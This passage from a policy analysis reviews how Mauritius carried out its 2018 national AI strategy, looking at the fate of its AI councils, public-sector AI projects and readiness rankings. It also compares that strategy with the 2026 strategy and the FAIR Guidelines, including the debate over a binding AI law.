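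A growth plan from 2018 may not have needed to contain all of this. Questions of economic justice and democratic governance reach well beyond AI, and the Working Group could not have settled them in a month. Hadebe and Chetty's warning about inequality is also a prediction about what could happen if the government carried out the strategy, and they did not measure harm from any particular project.

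Research ICT Africa has found comparable gaps elsewhere. Moyo and Chetty looked for ways to embed justice, equity and sustainability more deeply in Egypt's strategy for 2025–2030. *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens* (Nyakundi and Chetty, 2025) calls for stronger protection of rights, more public participation and a broader idea of sustainability. Most governments may write AI strategies mainly for growth and neglect these matters, or the framework may set a standard that few national strategies could meet. Because Egypt's strategy is much newer, its gaps suggest that the age of the Mauritian strategy is only part of the explanation.

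The more specific recommendations are more convincing because they would have served the strategy's own aims. A country with a declining population and too few AI specialists loses potential workers if women or disabled people cannot take up training. The campus could have recorded who applied, who got in and who graduated, at very little cost. Human rights assessments would have taken more time and money, so the government could have limited them to projects that affect people's health, income or access to public services. Environmental measurement was least connected to growth, but it could have started with the electricity meters at data centres, which the electricity company already had to read for billing.

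## What was carried out between 2018 and 2026

The Working Group left most of the follow-up to the proposed council, the MAIC, so the council's fate matters more than that of any single project. The sources conflict. Ndlovu and colleagues report that the government established the council in 2019 and that its ten members were overseeing projects and measuring their effects in 2023. But according to *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy*, the entry that Mauritius's contact point supplied to the OECD in 2025, the council was "never fully institutionalized". In *Before AI Shapes Mauritius*, Sivaramen's (2026) interview with the AI specialist Kwet Ng for L'Express, Ng said that the council never had statutory authority.

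These accounts could all be partly right. A minister could have named ten people to a council in 2019 without giving it a law, a budget or staff, and it could have met a few times and then lapsed. Ndlovu and colleagues' account of the council's work in 2023 is harder to accept. They give no source and name no member, meeting or decision. The tasks they describe are almost exactly those the Working Group proposed five years earlier, so they may have mistaken the plan for a description of what was happening. They also found no clear allocation for the council in the 2023 budget or the one before it.

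The other two sources have their own interests. By 2025 a new government was in office, so the contact point was describing a failure of the previous one. Ng is campaigning for an AI law and a regulator, and describing the council as powerless helps his case. However, his claim that no law established the MAIC is narrow, and anyone who knew of such a law could disprove it by citing it.

Jugnauth's own statements may have added to the confusion. Defi Media reported in November 2018 that he counted the creation of the council among the foundations his June budget had already laid. A later reader could easily have concluded that the council existed. A Cabinet decision naming the members, an answer in parliament or a line in a budget would settle whether it did, but none of these accounts cites one. Most likely the government announced the MAIC, possibly appointed it, and never gave it the means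 to do its job.

### The Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council

The government later created a broader body by law, the Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council (METC). Deepak Balgobin, then the technology minister, told an ITU policy forum in 2021 that the Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council Act dated from June of that year. The OECD dates the council itself to 2022.

*Mauritius AI Council* (2025), an OECD entry that describes the METC despite its title, reproduces the METC's five legal objects. Three are to advise the government on national policies, on the adoption of new technologies and on the conditions that companies and researchers need. The other two are to promote the use of emerging technologies and to coordinate the introduction of "ready-made" solutions. Balgobin described the work in more practical terms, saying that the METC would help businesses that ran into difficulties,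 look for shortcomings in existing laws and review courses so that they matched employers' needs. In 2018, the Working Group had similarly recommended updating old rules and reviewing university modules.

None of the five objects mentions AI by name, so the METC could have met its legal duties by working only on drones or blockchain. *Mauritius AI Strategy* describes the METC's responsibility for AI as "unofficial". The objects also leave out measuring social and economic effects, which had been one of the MAIC's main tasks.

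There is little evidence that the METC took up the 2018 strategy. *Mauritius AI Strategy* mentions an initiative to develop AI policies based on the strategy, but reports no result. According to *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy*, the METC did not focus on the 2018 recommendations, partly because they required significant resources and cooperation between sectors. This is believable, but it doesn't explain why the government didn't provide them. The government set the METC's budget, and in 2018 it had a committee under the Secretary to the Cabinet that could have made ministries cooperate.

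### The other recommendations

The table covers the period before the June 2025 budget, when a new government began its own AI programme. The third column shows which developments resulted from the strategy and which only came after it.

| 2018 recommendation | Documented follow-up | Link to the strategy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating council | MAIC possibly appointed in 2019; METC from 2022 | Direct for the MAIC; the OECD entry describes the METC as its "evolution" | Ndlovu and colleagues; *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* |
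| AI campus for about 100 students | An AI academy and a university centre of excellence, with no dates or student numbers | Asserted without evidence | Ndlovu and colleagues |
| Financial incentives | Research grants, a business incubator scheme and permits for investors | Not shown | Ndlovu and colleagues |
| Updating old rules | METC to look for gaps in the law | Indirect, through the METC | Balgobin |
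| Faster Intellectual Property Bill | No outcome in the reviews of the strategy | Unknown | None |
| Permanent ethics committee | No outcome in the reviews of the strategy | Unknown | None |
| New technology in public services | Sandbox framework in 2020; approval of a chatbot in 2021 | Not shown | See below |

The lack of a source for two rows does not mean that nothing happened. Parliament could have changed intellectual property law for reasons unrelated to the strategy, and a reviewer of AI policy might have missed the change.

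The 2020 sandbox framework let public bodies try out new technology. According to *AI initiatives from Mauritius*, the OECD's list for the country, a company had to offer a "minimum viable product", an early version with just enough features for a public body to judge whether it was suitable. A ministry could then reject a poor product before spending much on it. This fits the Working Group's plan to begin with pilots. But the framework covered innovative technologies in general, and the list does not mention any product that a ministry tested or bought.

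The chatbot is a clearer case of a project that followed the strategy but may not have resulted from it, since the separate digital plan of 2018 had also called for one. According to the Government of Mauritius' *Cabinet Meeting* (2021), a summary of decisions taken on 23 April, ministers agreed that the Ministry should develop a virtual assistant to answer citizens' questions at any hour. Ministries and departments would contribute to a shared store of answers. The decision shows only that the project was approved. In 2026 the government was still buying a virtual assistant for citizens, which suggests that the 2021 project either failed to deliver a lasting service or needed replacing.

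Public bodies put some AI into use. In February 2023, Deepak Balgobin gave a speech marking the completion of an AI platform for due diligence, the checks that a financial institution makes on a client or business partner (Balgobin, 2023, *Speech of Hon Deepak Balgobin*). The platform came out of the Public Sector Transformation Scheme. The National Assembly has also introduced a system that transcribes its debates almost in real time, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). Staff previously transcribed debates by hand, which created backlogs, and they still edit and approve the official record.

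The due diligence platform fits the strategy's interest in financial technology, and the transcription system fits its aim of better public services. This is weak evidence that the strategy influenced either project, because it covered so many sectors that almost any Mauritian AI project would fit some part of it. Stronger evidence would show that an official proposed, approved or paid for a project because of the strategy, and neither source contains any.

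### What the reviewers concluded

Ndlovu and colleagues judged the strategy in 2023 against four criteria:

- Technical feasibility covered the uptake of AI, progress towards the strategy's aims and the country's capacity. They praised the document as comprehensive, apart from the missing technical assessment.
- Economic and budgetary feasibility covered costs and likely benefits. They thought that the economy and the business rules favoured the strategy, despite the lack of a detailed budget.
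- Political and social viability covered support from politicians, which they rated as high, and from the public, which they could only guess at.
- Administrative ease covered whether institutions could interpret the strategy and carry it out. They rated this capacity as high.

The last finding is based on the mix of officials and experts in the Working Group and on the work of the MAIC. The Working Group's job was to write recommendations, so its membership is weak evidence of who would carry them out. If the MAIC hardly functioned, the finding has little support.

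Ndlovu and colleagues also wrote that the government had made "significant progress" with the recommendations, citing the university centre, unspecified research initiatives and financial incentives. Yet they listed the lack of accessible government evaluations among the strategy's gaps. Without evaluations or figures of their own, they could show that some activity had taken place but not how much of the strategy had been carried out.

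Ndlovu and colleagues' political criterion included support from later governments. Prime Minister Navinchandra Ramgoolam's government has since written a new strategy, the *National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, instead of adopting the old one. The new strategy's account of the country's digital history goes back to a government computing division founded in 1971 and a law of 1988, but leaves out the 2018 strategy. The support that Ndlovu and colleagues observed seems to have come mainly from the politicians who commissioned it.

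The OECD entry lists the lack of a plan, funding and accountability as causes, and each would have slowed the work. Without a plan, ministries had no deadlines. They had to fund any pilots with money taken from something else, and nobody was responsible for asking why a ministry had done nothing.

The pandemic may also have affected what was carried out. It reached Mauritius in March 2020, sixteen months after the strategy was published, and when the Cabinet approved the chatbot in April 2021, it was also dealing with vaccination, closed borders and support for artists who had lost their income. But Balgobin argued that the pandemic had made digital services more important, so it could have helped some projects and delayed others. It cannot explain why the government had not settled the council's powers and funding before the pandemic arrived.

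It is unclear whether officials ever evaluated the strategy. The same contact point added both OECD entries on 9 July 2025, but *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* gives "No" for whether an evaluation has taken place, while *Mauritius AI Strategy* gives "Yes", with results that are not public. The entry with "No" was updated later, but an unpublished evaluation could still exist. One entry also lists the strategy as complete in 2018, which can only refer to the writing of the report, while the other lists it as "proposed or under development".

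### Readiness rankings

Mauritius ranked 57th in the world and first in Africa in the 2022 Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Ndlovu and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign of a strong foundation, but it is poor evidence that the government carried out the strategy. The index measures the conditions for using AI, such as good internet access and competent institutions, which a country can have without completing any AI projects. When Mauritius ranked first in Africa, its AI council had no clear budget.

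If an index gives points for publishing a national AI strategy, Mauritius would have gained them in 2018 and kept them whether or not it carried out the strategy. To measure implementation, an index would have to count things such as systems in use, money spent and specialists trained.

In discussing the rankings, the government's 2026 strategy cites strong scores for governance and digital infrastructure, but also a small pool of specialised AI workers, few AI companies and little advanced research. The 2018 strategy was meant to address a shortage of AI expertise, among other problems. Its skills programme, whether or not it was carried out, had not removed that shortage.

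### The new start in 2025

The June 2025 budget was the first in which the government allocated a specific sum to an AI programme, if Ng is right that political will and a budget had not coincided before. According to the Economic Development Board's *Budget 2025-2026* (2025), the Ministry would set up an AI Unit and a programme for start-ups that use AI. The government also allocated 25 million rupees to a Public Sector AI Programme to equip ministries with AI tools. The Board lists this programme separately from the AI Unit and gives no sum for the unit, although the 25 million rupees is sometimes mistaken for the unit's budget.

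The 25 million rupees is about $550,000 at the exchange rate in Bloomberg Tax's *Mauritius Assembly Considers 2025-26 Finance Bill to Implement Budget Measures* (2025), or roughly $27,500 per ministry if twenty ministries shared it equally. That could pay for software subscriptions and some training, but hardly for a system designed around one ministry's records.

Small companies could also deduct up to 150,000 rupees of AI investment from their taxable income. A deduction is worth much less than a tax credit of the same size because it reduces taxable income, not the tax itself. At a tax rate of 15%, for example, the full deduction would save a company 22,500 rupees, or about $500, which might persuade a shop to try an AI subscription.

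Other measures in the budget resembled those in the 2018 strategy. All public higher education courses would include a compulsory AI module, whereas the Working Group had wanted compulsory coding. A state agricultural institute would offer AI subscription services to food producers, and the financial regulator would add an AI assistant to its licensing website. The budget also covered tourism, which is not mentioned in the published summaries of the 2018 strategy.

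### The 2026 strategy

Technology minister Avinash Ramtohul launched the new strategy and the FAIR Guidelines on 9 April 2026. Some accounts date the launch to 10 April, probably because UNDP announced it that day. Businesses had a much larger part in the drafting than in 2018. Five working groups prepared the material, and Kevin Ramkaloan, chief executive of the business association Business Mauritius, chaired the core team.

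UNDP also consulted energy companies, telecoms operators, universities, start-ups and others. UNDP (2026) described these consultations on 13 March, when the government was supposedly still formulating the strategy, but Ramgoolam's foreword is dated 13 February. Unless the consultations took place well before UNDP wrote about them, they probably came too late to change much.

The table compares the main provisions of the two strategies.

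| Provision | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A ten-member MAIC, still to be set up | An AI Unit already at work, and a National AI Council "to be constituted" |
| Funding | Grants, tax credits and equity finance, with no dedicated money | An AI Innovation Fund, with no sum named |
| Ethics | A permanent committee | Nine ethical principles and the FAIR Guidelines |
| Skills | A campus for about 100 students, foreign experts and compulsory coding | AI education for the whole population, certificates, centres of excellence and a fellowship for foreign experts |

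The AI Unit is the most important difference, because it led the work on the 2026 strategy and remains in the Ministry to carry it out. The government has also named a lead authority for each of five areas, including data protection and cybersecurity, and set how often it will review them, which partly addresses the complaint about accountability. However, the proposed National AI Council would share the lead on AI governance with the Ministry, and eight years after Jugnauth first promised an AI council, the government had again only proposed one.

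TechCabal's *Mauritius' new AI policy makes ethics mandatory, not optional* describes a fuller role for the council, which would coordinate projects and measure their social and economic effects. Foreign experts and people from business would support it. This closely matches the MAIC of 2018, and TechCabal may have confused the two strategies. The 2026 text calls the council a "central coordinating authority" and does not describe its membership.

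Funding has changed less. The Innovation Fund would pay for prototypes and help researchers turn their results into products, but the government did not say how much it would contribute. The accounts of the launch were written in April 2026, too early to show whether the 2026-27 budget provided any money. UNDP had planned an implementation roadmap and an investment map to go with the strategy, and the map would be the natural place for such figures. The government also states that its examples of AI projects, such as fraud detection and traffic lights that respond to congestion, are not commitments, which leaves few promises precise enough to test in 2030.

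The skills provisions cover far more people than those of 2018. The government divides the population into nine groups, from pre-school children to retired people and senior officials, and plans lessons in several languages by radio, print and community sessions as well as online. It also promises material suited to disabled people and attention to gender equality. Hendawy and Ansari had criticised the 2018 strategy for overlooking the general public, which these plans address. They would also cost more than one small campus. The programme has three phases but no dates, so there is no way to tell whether it is on schedule.

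### The FAIR Guidelines and the case for a law

FAIR stands for fairness, accountability, integrity and inclusion, and responsibility. According to TechCabal, the guidelines cover both foreign and local AI systems, from design to retirement. Under the guidelines, developers should test for bias in high-risk areas such as financial technology, and foreign suppliers should name a representative in Mauritius who can answer for the results. If a bank's program refuses someone a loan, the bank should be able to identify who was responsible and show a record of how the program reached its decision.

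The guidelines are not binding, despite TechCabal's headline, and a company that ignores them faces no fine. The government calls them a first draft. They could still have some effect if ministries refuse to buy noncompliant systems, because the state is a large customer in a small economy. This would require procurement rules, which the strategy lists as a task for the Ministry and the future council.

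The government has decided against a single AI law for now. It prefers to let existing regulators, such as the central bank and the Data Protection Commissioner, issue rules for their own areas and adjust them as the technology changes. The Financial Services Commission has already published nine principles for the responsible use of AI, and the Higher Education Commission has its own guidelines.

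Ng thinks this repeats the mistake of 2018. He told Sivaramen that seven years had passed without enforceable rules because the MAIC had no legal authority. He also said companies were already using AI to score borrowers who had no right to an explanation. He wants a law modelled partly on the European Union's and a regulator to enforce it. He argues that companies that sell to Europe will have to meet European rules anyway, and that investors prefer legal certainty.

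The regulator would be hard to staff. Ng accepts that few people in Mauritius have the technical knowledge to regulate AI, and that banks and software companies can pay them more than the civil service does. He proposes introducing the rules over three years, starting with outright bans and transparency duties, and funding the regulator partly from fees so that it can pay competitive salaries. The government's approach avoids the cost of a new institution, but existing regulators also need AI specialists and face the same shortage. The METC also shows that a law alone would not be enough, since it was backed by an act of parliament and still did little with the 2018 recommendations.

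### Results so far

The new programme launched only recently, and its documented results are modest. The AI Unit exists and has published the strategy and the guidelines in machine-readable form. It has also built a prototype of DIVA, the virtual assistant that the government wants to place in all its mobile services. The prototype draws its answers from only three government documents, so it can explain the AI strategy but cannot renew a licence or look up a pension. According to the Mauritius AI Unit's *Public AI Documents*, the government is procuring the official version separately.
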